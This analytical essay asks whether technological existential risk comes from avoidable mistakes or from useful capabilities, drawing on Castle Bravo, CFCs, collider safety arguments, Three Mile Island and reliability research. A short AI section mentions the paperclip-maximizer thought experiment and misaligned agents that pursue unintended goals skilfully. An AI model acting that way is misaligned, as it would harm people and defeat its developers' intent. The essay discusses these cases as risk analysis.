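# Do existential risks from technology come from avoidable mistakes or from useful capabilities themselves?

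## The two views and what "avoidable" means

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and artificial intelligence (AI) might carry such a risk. People who worry about these technologies disagree about where the risk comes from. Some expect a catastrophe to come from mistakes that better knowledge, design or management would prevent. Others expect it to come from the same abilities that make a technology useful, so that the technology could destroy its makers even while working as they intended.

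Two nuclear explosions show the difference. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, as the scientist Michael Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*. The excess alone was about 600 times the Hiroshima blast, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. With better physics, the designers could have warned the people downwind. The much smaller bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 worked as designed, so better physics would not have helped the people there.

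Neither explosion came near to ending humanity. A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or ruin on a global scale that falls short of extinction, and writers set the lower limit in different places. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), puts it at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Existential catastrophe is a higher bar, and the clause about future potential adds philosophical assumptions to its definition. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential-risk research, describes an approach that counts even a failure to reach an enormously valuable, technologically mature future as an existential catastrophe. The dispute about sources doesn't depend on going that far, because extinction alone is enough to argue about. Since no civilization seems to have destroyed itself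 with its own inventions, as Bostrom notes, both sides have to argue from smaller disasters and from reasoning about what could follow.

### The error view

On the error view, technological catastrophes come mainly from mistakes that better choices would avoid. Its proponents think people can correct these mistakes and keep the technology and its benefits, even if the mistakes are common and serious.

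The physicist David Deutsch gives the view its broadest form. In an interview with John Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he defined optimism as the proposition that "all evils are due to a lack of knowledge", which reason and science can supply. In his view, only the laws of physics set limits that can't be overcome. An optimist in this sense can still be quite worried, and Deutsch told Horgan that his greatest fear is weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies, together with the lack of any plan to defend people from them. So for Deutsch, even the danger from a bomb that works perfectly comes from a lack of knowledge, because people have not yet learned how to defend themselves or how to live without war.

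Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, bases his argument on how engineers behave. A well-known thought experiment imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns people into paperclips because nothing in its goal forbids it. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, Pinker answers that this is why nobody would build one. He argues that engineers never design a complex technology to do one thing regardless of the effects on everything else, and that even his food processor has a safety guard. In a passage that Marginal Revolution posted as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he also objects that arguments for an AI catastrophe pile one dubious assumption on another and take no account of the history of technology.

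That history supports the error view. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years, according to Nielsen, who is on the other side of the argument. Crashes are visible and cost airlines and manufacturers a lot of money, and engineers learn from them. Nobody had to give up flying to make it safer. It is unclear how far this pattern extends. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety badly when the harm takes decades to appear or falls on people other than the customer.

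Evidence about how often engineers leave out safeguards directly tests Pinker's claim. Evidence against Deutsch's claim is much harder to imagine, because after any catastrophe one could name some knowledge that would have prevented it. His principle is therefore about whether problems have solutions, and we can infer little from it about which problems will arise or whether the solutions will come in time.

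### The capability view

On the capability view, technological catastrophes come mainly from abilities whose usefulness and danger have the same source. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on American nuclear weapons, took this view in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), where he wrote that the crisis he saw coming did not arise from "accidental events or human errors". He expected cheap nuclear energy, automation and climate control, and thought that all of these useful technologies would also lend themselves to destruction. For example, the insights needed for the most constructive climate scheme would also serve climatic warfare. He thought that banning one especially harmful invention would not solve the problem, because the danger was "intrinsic" to technological power itself.

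"Intrinsic" needs qualifying, because von Neumann also wrote that the crisis was inherent in technology's relation to geography and to political organization. Weapons could now reach across the earth, while the states that held them were still sized for an older kind of war. The same bomb would presumably be less dangerous in a better-organized world. So even in this early and severe version of the view, the danger depends partly on the society that receives the technology.

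Later writers have extended the idea beyond weapons. Knowledge or tools are called dual use when they serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and Nielsen argues that any deep enough understanding of reality is inherently dual use. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also points out that it does not imply that civilization is doomed.

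The two views differ on how much danger of catastrophe would remain if every engineer were competent, every prediction correct and every safeguard in place. Most of it would be gone if the error view is right, but most would remain if the capability view is right, because people would still have conflicting aims and would have excellent tools for pursuing them.

### Where the danger comes from, and who could avoid it

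Arguments between the two camps tend to go wrong because "avoidable" can mean two things. Someone who calls a disaster avoidable may mean that something malfunctioned and a better engineer would have caught it, or that somebody could have chosen differently, for instance by never building the technology. The first meaning concerns the source of the danger, which may be malfunction (including unforeseen effects) or proper function. The second concerns who could have prevented the disaster: one developer, all developers acting together, or nobody. Any answer about the source is compatible with any answer about who could have prevented it.

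| | One developer could avoid it | Only all developers together could avoid it | Nobody could avoid it at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction or unforeseen effect | The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 | Accident-prone autonomous weapons that each army fields because its rivals do | Damage from CFCs, before anyone knew what they did to the ozone layer |
| Proper function | The atomic bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 | The cobalt bomb, which every nuclear state has apparently left unbuilt | A nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home (hypothetical) |

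The bottom row shows that people can avoid an inherent danger by going without the technology, or without using it. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed hydrogen bombs salted with cobalt, and projected that a small number of them could make the entire world uninhabitable. Nielsen doubts that they would be so destructive, but as far as anyone knows no state has built one. Better engineering could not have made such a bomb harmless, since its purpose was to do harm, but states could avoid the danger by not building it. They gave up little by doing so, because a cobalt bomb has no important peaceful use. People give up far more when they forgo a technology whose underlying knowledge also produces medicines or electricity. The two views differ most in these cases, because the error view holds that people can remove a mistake and keep the benefits, while the capability view holds that avoiding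 the danger often means losing them.

A mistake may be unavoidable. The inventors of CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, meant to help people, and ordinary care would not have prevented the harm, because nobody had yet worked out the relevant chemistry of the upper atmosphere. Once scientists had worked it out, governments could prevent further damage by acting together, and they did so through the Montreal Protocol. A company that went on making CFCs knew what would follow, so it was no longer making a mistake in quite the same sense. New knowledge can therefore change a danger's place in the table, affecting both whether it is avoidable and whether it comes from a mistake.

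The Uber crash is a difficult case for Pinker because the makers of a complex technology disabled an obvious safeguard. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) report in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. A single company could certainly have left the brake on, which is why the case is in the left-hand column, but the pressure on the engineers came partly from outside the company.

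That outside pressure becomes the main obstacle with autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would adopt such weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. An army that holds back alone may lose, even if its generals know the machines are prone to accidents.

The home-made nuclear bomb is a thought experiment from Bostrom, who asks what would have happened if people could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom attributes this to luck. The table has no real case in that cell. "Nobody" also has to mean nobody under institutions like today's, because Bostrom thinks that much stronger policing and global governance could stabilize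 even such a world.

Deutsch would expect a danger to stay in the right-hand column only until someone learns what to do about it. Bostrom allows for a world that becomes permanently vulnerable because no protective technology is possible. These positions are closer than they look, because Deutsch makes an exception for the laws of physics. If physics rules out a defence against some cheap weapon, more knowledge won't provide one, although people might still learn how to keep anyone from building or using the weapon.

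### Accident, misuse and structure

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps towards a goal. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. An aligned system that helps its user design a weapon has functioned properly, so the harm belongs in the bottom row of the table. A misaligned agent is harder to classify because its developers got something they did not intend, which sounds like a malfunction, but it might cause harm by planning extremely well.

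In 2019, analysts commonly divided AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically and often maliciously. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that year that this division leads analysts to focus on the last step before the harm, and so on a careless engineer or malicious user who should have behaved differently. They added structural risk, in which technology changes the situation people face, or competition pushes people towards dangerous choices. In such cases, the risk would stay about the same even if any one person behaved better.

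Their example is the railway system of 1914, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. According to a prominent interpretation that historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war.

The three categories are useful, but they sort risks by different criteria. Accident and misuse differ mostly in the source of the harm, since a malicious user normally needs the tool to work. The structural category concerns who could avoid the harm, and it includes both railways that function and autonomous weapons that fail, so a person could accept that most AI risk is structural and still hold either view. Misuse comes closest to supporting the capability view directly, though even there a developer may have been careless about who got access.

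In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant suggested that unintended catastrophes caused by negligence would fall between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that calling something an accident does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah's point seems right for products that a company releases. It also means that calling a disaster an accident leaves open whether anyone could reasonably have prevented it.

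### Counting published risks by cause

One way to approach the question is to count risks by cause. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and classifications, and found enough detail to sort 1,480 of them by cause. It recorded whether the source attributed each risk to a person or to an AI system, and whether the source presented the outcome as intentional.

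AI systems account for 42 per cent of the risks and human decisions for 38 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent arise from interaction between the two or have no clear cause. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35 per cent, and for the other 30 per cent the intent was unclear in the source. The most common combination of cause, intent and timing is deliberate human action after an AI system's release, at 18 per cent, followed by unintended outcomes of an AI system's own actions after release, at 14 per cent. These two figures do not measure support for the capability view and the error view.

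That reading doesn't work. The most basic reason is that these figures are shares of entries in lists, so an entry on plagiarism can count for as much as one on a pandemic. Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are. Even a perfect count would show only what people who list AI risks choose to write about. A single reviewer coded each risk, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort them the same way.

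The categories don't match the two views either. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional when it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which is broader than the everyday meaning. A manufacturer that kept producing CFCs after learning that they damage the ozone layer would qualify, even if it didn't want the damage. Intentional human action can therefore include both a terrorist using a tool that works and a company knowingly releasing one that doesn't, and these cases support opposite views. A misaligned agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal could be classified as either intentional or unintentional, because the reviewers followed the wording of the original documents.

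The team also did not record who could have prevented the harm. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators might address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards. The Uber crash shows why the missing information can matter. The car had detected the victim, and the engineers had disabled the brake on purpose, so more training would probably have taught them little. Requiring every company testing such cars to keep the brake enabled might have helped more, because no company would then have looked worse than its rivals for complying.

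## Unforeseen effects and the limits of knowledge

The engineers who disabled the Uber car's emergency brake knew what they were switching off, but the scientists who set off the Castle Bravo bomb in 1954 did not fully understand what it would do. It was far more powerful than they had predicted, and the worst fallout came from a part of the cloud they had thought harmless. This kind of ignorance fits the error view well because the remedy is to learn more, but that remedy works only if someone thinks of the right question and answers it in time.

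### What went wrong at Bikini

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium is scarce, so Bravo's designers used lithium to produce it during the explosion. A neutron that hits a nucleus of lithium-6, the rarer natural form, splits it into helium and tritium. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work, 37 to 40 per cent of Bravo's lithium was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to do almost nothing. They forecast a yield of 6 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), with a range of 4 to 8.

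The bomb went off on an artificial island on the reef early on 1 March 1954. The usual explanation for its 15-megaton yield, which Nielsen also gives, is that lithium-7 was far from inert. Fast neutrons can split it too, which supposedly gave the bomb a large supply of tritium that nobody had planned for.

That explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024) call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. Modern calculations at Los Alamos, where they work and where Bravo was designed, show that lithium-7 added little to the yield. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results using that laboratory's own programs. The designers did know little about lithium-7, since the estimate of how readily fast neutrons turn it into tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But this gap doesn't seem to have caused the unexpected yield.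 Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

A later test in the same series fits their conclusion. The lithium in the Union bomb was 95 per cent lithium-6, yet the bomb yielded 6.9 megatons, about twice its original forecast, by the Nuclear Weapon Archive's figures. One test isn't much evidence, but it suggests that the calculations had a broader fault.

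Seventy years later, experts still can't say which mistake Bravo's designers made, which is a slight problem for the error view. The designers did learn to trust their forecasts less, and this was useful even though they didn't know why the forecasts were bad. After Bravo, they doubled their estimate for the next bomb, Romeo, from 4 megatons to 8 and raised the top of its range to 15. Romeo yielded 11 megatons, above the new estimate but within the range.

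The extra power was also not the main reason fallout reached the islanders. In *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) conclude that it would have reached the inhabited atolls even if the bomb had performed as designed. They add that 15 megatons was "not a total surprise". The task force running the test had asked the designers for an upper limit to use in safety planning, and 11 days before the test they gave a figure about that high. The range of 4 to 8 megatons presumably described the likely yields, not the maximum.

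The more serious error concerned the cloud. After Ivy Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, scientists could account for only about 5 per cent of the radioactive debris. Many inferred that the rest had risen into the stratosphere and stayed there until it was too dispersed and too weakly radioactive to matter. The task force did not treat this as proven, but its fallout forecast for Bravo assumed that the dangerous debris would come from a column 15 miles wide, reaching up to the base of the stratosphere. To add safety margins, the planners counted 12 hours of fallout where experience suggested 6, included smaller particles than before, and widened the area downwind.

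None of these margins helped, because most of the fallout came from above the column. The explosion threw pulverized coral into a stratospheric cloud that spread to about 100 miles across, and many of the grains were heavy enough to fall within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The United States evacuated more than 230 people, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024), and Rongelap, one of the worst-hit atolls, became uninhabitable. A crew member of the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat, later died.

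Ignorance doesn't excuse all of this. Before the 1952 test, the task force moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship because nobody knew how the fallout from so large a bomb would behave. It didn't evacuate Rongelap before the 1954 test. Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft sampling the 1952 cloud, had reported possible fallout from its stratospheric part, but the planners regarded this as more of an academic problem than a safety one. A temporary evacuation would have protected the islanders whichever theory of fallout was right.

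### The calculation that had to be right

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that could make nearby nuclei fuse in turn until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in a 1982 interview that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". As Nautilus recounts, he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

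Teller and his colleagues Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the case against ignition in 1946. For the burning to spread, each newly heated region of air has to gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Hot electrons radiate energy, and because air is so transparent, most of that radiation escapes without heating the air nearby. The three physicists deliberately assumed that nitrogen was much more reactive than they had reason to think, but still found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", in the words of the report's summary, reprinted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

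The report ends with a call for more work, because its argument was complex and had little experimental support. It also leaves open a remote possibility of the air burning in some less simple way. In 1979 physicists at Livermore ruled out a self-spreading nuclear explosion in the atmosphere or the oceans.

Physicists from much the same community got the atmosphere right and Bravo wrong, and Nielsen is glad it was that way round. This was partly because the two problems were different. Bravo's designers had to predict its yield, while the 1946 report only had to show that one quantity was larger than another. Its physicists could therefore choose the more dangerous option for every doubtful assumption and check whether the result still held. This method is safer, but it can still fail. Bravo's fallout planners had also chosen assumptions that leaned towards danger, but they failed because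 they had left out the main source of fallout.

The success of the ignition calculation is also weak evidence that such calculations are reliable in general, because nobody would have survived to record the failure if the physicists had been wrong.

### How far to trust a very small number

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean "the catastrophe occurs" and A mean "the argument is sound". Then

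P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X|A). Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion. The second is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, roughly a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9 per cent of it comes from the possibility of error.

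Reducing the probability of disaster that a safety report calculates hardly lowers the overall estimate of the risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would make a black hole that destroyed the Earth. A number that small adds effectively nothing to the overall estimate, which then depends on how likely the report's argument is to be wrong and how likely disaster would be if it were.

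Both of those inputs are hard to estimate. For the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues cite research on retractions in biomedicine, which estimated that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Papers can have serious flaws without being retracted, so one in a thousand may be too low, although physics may be more reliable than medicine. The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is closer to a guess, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If that chance were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the correction would be negligible and the report's figure would stand.

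An episode at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York illustrates both points. Before its collider started up, critics worried that it might produce a strange form of matter that would convert the whole Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and stars are still there. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues stress that the original argument was flawed, but they give less emphasis to the fact that its conclusion was right.

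Independent arguments are the best protection because all of them would have to fail together. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three in sequence. Any black hole should evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it could be dangerous only if it also lost its electric charge quickly, which current physics makes unlikely. If it survived and lost its charge, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or be of a kind that would already have destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought this case was much stronger than a single argument, but they still wanted more work done before the collider started.

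They also cite Bravo as a case of scientists having an adequate theory but applying too narrow a model. They were referring to lithium-7, an example that now looks weak. Their description fits the fallout forecast much better. The planners knew that particles fall and that winds carry them, but they left the largest part of the cloud out of their model.

One objection to this reasoning is that it forbids everything, since no argument for the safety of anything is certain. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't end the world, but nobody knows of a way it could, and holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends taking even small probabilities seriously when the possible disaster is large enough, argues that the same objection is irrelevant to AI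 because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It also notes that decision-makers often have to work with rough and contested probabilities, since doing nothing is itself a choice.

### Ozone and the luck of the chemistry

The formula applies only when there is an argument to assess. When manufacturers began selling CFCs around 1930, nobody had argued that they were safe for the ozone layer, because nobody had thought to ask. CFCs were popular partly because their stability made them safe to have in a kitchen. The same stability let them drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because it comes out of each round of reactions unchanged. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, 13 years before the Montreal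 Protocol.

The CFC case supports the error view, because scientists found the mistake, industry found substitutes, and people kept their refrigerators. But the delay of more than 40 years was survivable only because the products used chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys far more ozone per atom, and nobody had checked that difference. If industry had used bromine compounds instead, severe damage might have arrived before anyone had the knowledge or instruments to explain it. Bostrom argues that luck, not careful policy, has so far kept civilization from inventing something that destroys it. That seems right for CFCs, at least, since care played very little part before 1974.

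### Whether the knowledge arrives in time

Deutsch's principle, that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, easily accounts for both Bravo and the damage to the ozone layer. It also gives a reason to reject the precautionary principle, at least in its strict form, under which people should avoid anything they do not know to be safe. Humanity already faces natural dangers, such as asteroids and pandemics, and needs new knowledge to defend itself against them. A rule that slows discovery prolongs those dangers. The rule also cannot single out technologies that will have unforeseen effects. In 1930 it would have given no more reason to stop CFCs than any other new chemical, so stopping CFCs would have meant stopping nearly all of them.

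I find this convincing against a general ban on the unfamiliar, but it is a weak argument against less restrictive precautions. For example, moving the people of Rongelap onto a ship for a few days would not have held back physics.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees debated Deutsch in *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015). Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics, and warned of catastrophic risks. Someone with this view can agree with Deutsch that the necessary knowledge exists or soon will, and still doubt that governments will act on it. Plank's report about the 1952 cloud is a small example, since Bravo's planners had the warning and set it aside. Deutsch could reply that knowing how to run better institutions is also knowledge, and that people lack it. The reply is consistent, but it makes the principle less reassuring, because such political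 knowledge has tended to come slowly.

Timing is a harder problem for Deutsch. People usually learn by making mistakes and correcting them. After the Bravo test, for example, the United States enlarged the exclusion zone for the remaining tests to 570,000 square miles. An error that killed everyone would leave nobody to correct it, and Nielsen sees no inherent reason for defences to improve as fast as people discover new threats. Many defences need whole societies to coordinate, which they can do only as fast as their institutions allow.

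The best answer Deutsch could give is the ignition calculation. Physicists considered a potentially fatal error, criticized one another's reasoning and ruled it out without having to test it. People can therefore learn about some kinds of disaster before one has happened. But the physicists could do this only because Teller had thought of the danger, and nobody thought of the danger from CFCs for four decades. How reassuring Deutsch's principle is about existential risk depends largely on which case is more typical, which can't be judged from two examples.

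### Whether an attack is a mistake

In October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that there was no chance of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. Teller thought the danger lay in human behaviour, not in physical nature. A government that drops a hydrogen bomb on a city may know exactly what will happen.

Deutsch would still blame a lack of knowledge about defence and about how to live without war, and one might add that the attackers were mistaken about morality. Both explanations may be true, but they define "mistake" so broadly that every catastrophe counts as one, and the error view then no longer conflicts with any other view.

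A narrower test is whether the people responsible would have acted differently if they had understood the effects of their actions. Bravo's planners probably would have, since their policy was to protect people against the largest possible yield, and they would hardly have left the islanders in place if they had understood how the cloud would behave. The early makers of CFCs might also have changed course. Better knowledge of the technology reduces the danger in cases like these. It would not stop a deliberate attacker, and might even make the attack more effective. Reducing that danger requires different knowledge, such as how to build a defence or keep the peace, which the attacker's opponents have to acquire before the attack.

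## Accidents in complex systems

Castle Bravo's planners misjudged the fallout because of one bad assumption about the cloud, which somebody could have corrected beforehand. Some accidents may involve no such mistake. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will eventually produce a serious accident, however careful their operators are. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though they may be rare. If Perrow was right, correcting individual mistakes would never make such a system safe, which would be a problem for the error view.

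### Complexity and coupling

Perrow thought that a system needs two properties to be prone to normal accidents. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. Chemical plants, for example, use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one stage can cause trouble in the other. An assembly line has few links of this kind. The second is tight coupling, or a lack of slack. In a tightly coupled system, the steps have to follow a fixed order and cannot be delayed, and substitutes are hard to find.

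Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) explains that many systems are either complex or tightly coupled, but not both. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody can stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails, engineers can understand what gave way. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets several small faults combine to defeat the safeguards and confuse the operators, and tight coupling lets the damage spread before they work out what is happening.

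### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted on 28 March 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes what happened in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The accident began outside the nuclear part of the plant, when pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.

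The operators didn't know this because a light in the control room indicated that the valve was closed. The light only showed which signal the valve had received. No instrument measured the water level around the reactor core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank. This normally worked, but during the accident the pressurizer was filling up while the core was losing water. Emergency pumps were adding water, and the operators cut the flow because they had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely. The core overheated and more than half of it melted.

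Both of Perrow's conditions played a part. The faults together produced readings that made the wrong action look right. The operators also had little time, because this type of steam generator could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in some other designs. Perrow counted four failures and thought the operators would have handled any one of them easily. Very little radiation escaped, and the NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people nearby received an average dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

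An almost identical accident had begun 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. According to the American Nuclear Society's *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*, the plant and its operators behaved in virtually the same way for the first 20 minutes, and then one operator realized what was wrong. The reactor was also running at only about 9 per cent capacity. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, investigated and wrote a memo proposing a warning to other plants. Colleagues passed the memo around the company for months, and it stalled in the customer service division. Babcock & Wilcox sent it out only after Three Mile Island.

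*Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) concludes that management failures readily explain the accident and that it was not a normal accident. This challenges Perrow's theory, because Three Mile Island was its leading example. Perrow knew about the earlier warning memo but thought that warnings stand out mainly in hindsight. Power companies were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year. Some Babcock & Wilcox experts also thought the memo's advice was dangerous. They changed their minds after the accident, but the new instructions then caused danger at another plant, and the final version was closer to the old instructions.

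Hopkins explains this accident better than Perrow does. The memo described the action that later uncovered the core, and it would have been easy to send. But Perrow's reply still has some merit, because experts were unsure of the right instructions even after a reactor had melted. A better-managed company would probably have prevented this accident but might not have prevented the next one, with a different combination of faults.

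### Organizations that rarely fail

Other researchers looked for organizations that do dangerous work with very few disasters. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reported on US Navy aircraft carriers, which they were studying alongside air traffic control and a Californian electricity grid. Safety seems hard to achieve on a carrier because jets take off and land on a short, moving deck among fuel and live bombs, and almost the entire crew changes about every 40 months.

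Rochlin and colleagues found that even the lowest-ranked sailors on an aircraft carrier's deck must stop flights as soon as they see certain dangers. The Navy doesn't punish sailors who turn out to be wrong, and often praises those who are right. Nearly everyone aboard is both teaching and learning a job, and newcomers keep questioning the established procedures, so the crew has little chance to become complacent. The manuals record actions that went badly. When the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from one carrier's preparation, the risks to people and equipment visibly rose.

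These researchers do not assume that people are perfectly rational. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes their claim that a well-designed organization can compensate for its members' weaknesses. On this account, disasters are avoidable even though mistakes are inevitable, which is close to the error view.

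However, the organizations these researchers chose may lack Perrow's two conditions. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. The researchers went aboard aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a carrier can delay or divert its flights. Roberts also concedes in *Organizing for Reliability* that the units in the original studies did not necessarily represent their larger organizations.

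These organizations could also survive their failures. Dulac and colleagues note that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. A carrier can lose an aircraft, keep sailing and add a rule to the manual. An organization whose first serious failure would destroy it can't build up its manual this way. It can run simulations, but these cover only failures someone has imagined.

### What Perrow's theory rules out

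The success of air traffic control also counts against Perrow's pessimism, since it shows that people can remove tight coupling on purpose. Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow wrongly treated redundancy, the use of backup parts, as the only way to make a system safer. Redundancy does add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. But engineers can also simplify a design, separate its parts or use less hazardous materials. They can also limit the harm from accidents they haven't foreseen, for example by providing lifeboats, which help whatever sinks the ship.

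The criticism is slightly unfair, because in 2001 Perrow listed this kind of redesign as an alternative to abandoning a dangerous system. The main disagreement is about how much performance a safer design sacrifices. Perrow notes that Canadian reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. Dulac and colleagues think that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. If they are right, normal accidents give only limited support to the capability view. Complexity and tight coupling often come from the pursuit of performance, so the danger and some of the usefulness have the same source. But a country that chose the safer reactor would still have nuclear electricity, though it would produce it less efficiently.

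A more basic problem is that Perrow's theory is hard to refute. In 1981 he wrote that American nuclear plants had already had at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents and that about 16 more would follow within five years, but he did not say exactly what would count as one. The theory gives no accident rate, so a complex system can run safely for decades without contradicting it. Disasters don't necessarily test it either. Perrow decided that the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were avoidable and therefore not normal accidents.

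A fair test of Perrow's theory would rate systems for complexity and coupling before anyone looked at their accident records, then check whether those with high ratings had more accidents of the kind he described. Without such a test, the theory is more useful as a guide to where designers should look for trouble than as proof that they can't prevent it.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This history seemed to favour the reliability researchers, because no American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion or started a war by mistake. Sagan examined the accidents and near misses that had occurred and asked which theory explained them better.

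On 24 November 1961, the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, suddenly lost contact with its early-warning radars, including the one at Thule in Greenland. The connections were supposed to have several independent routes, so it seemed that either all of them had failed by coincidence or the Soviet Union had attacked. As Alan Phillips recounts in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*, the command alerted its bases across the United States, and B-52 crews started their engines and waited for orders. Then a B-52 already in the air near Thule radioed the radar station and reported that there had been no attack. All the routes passed through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

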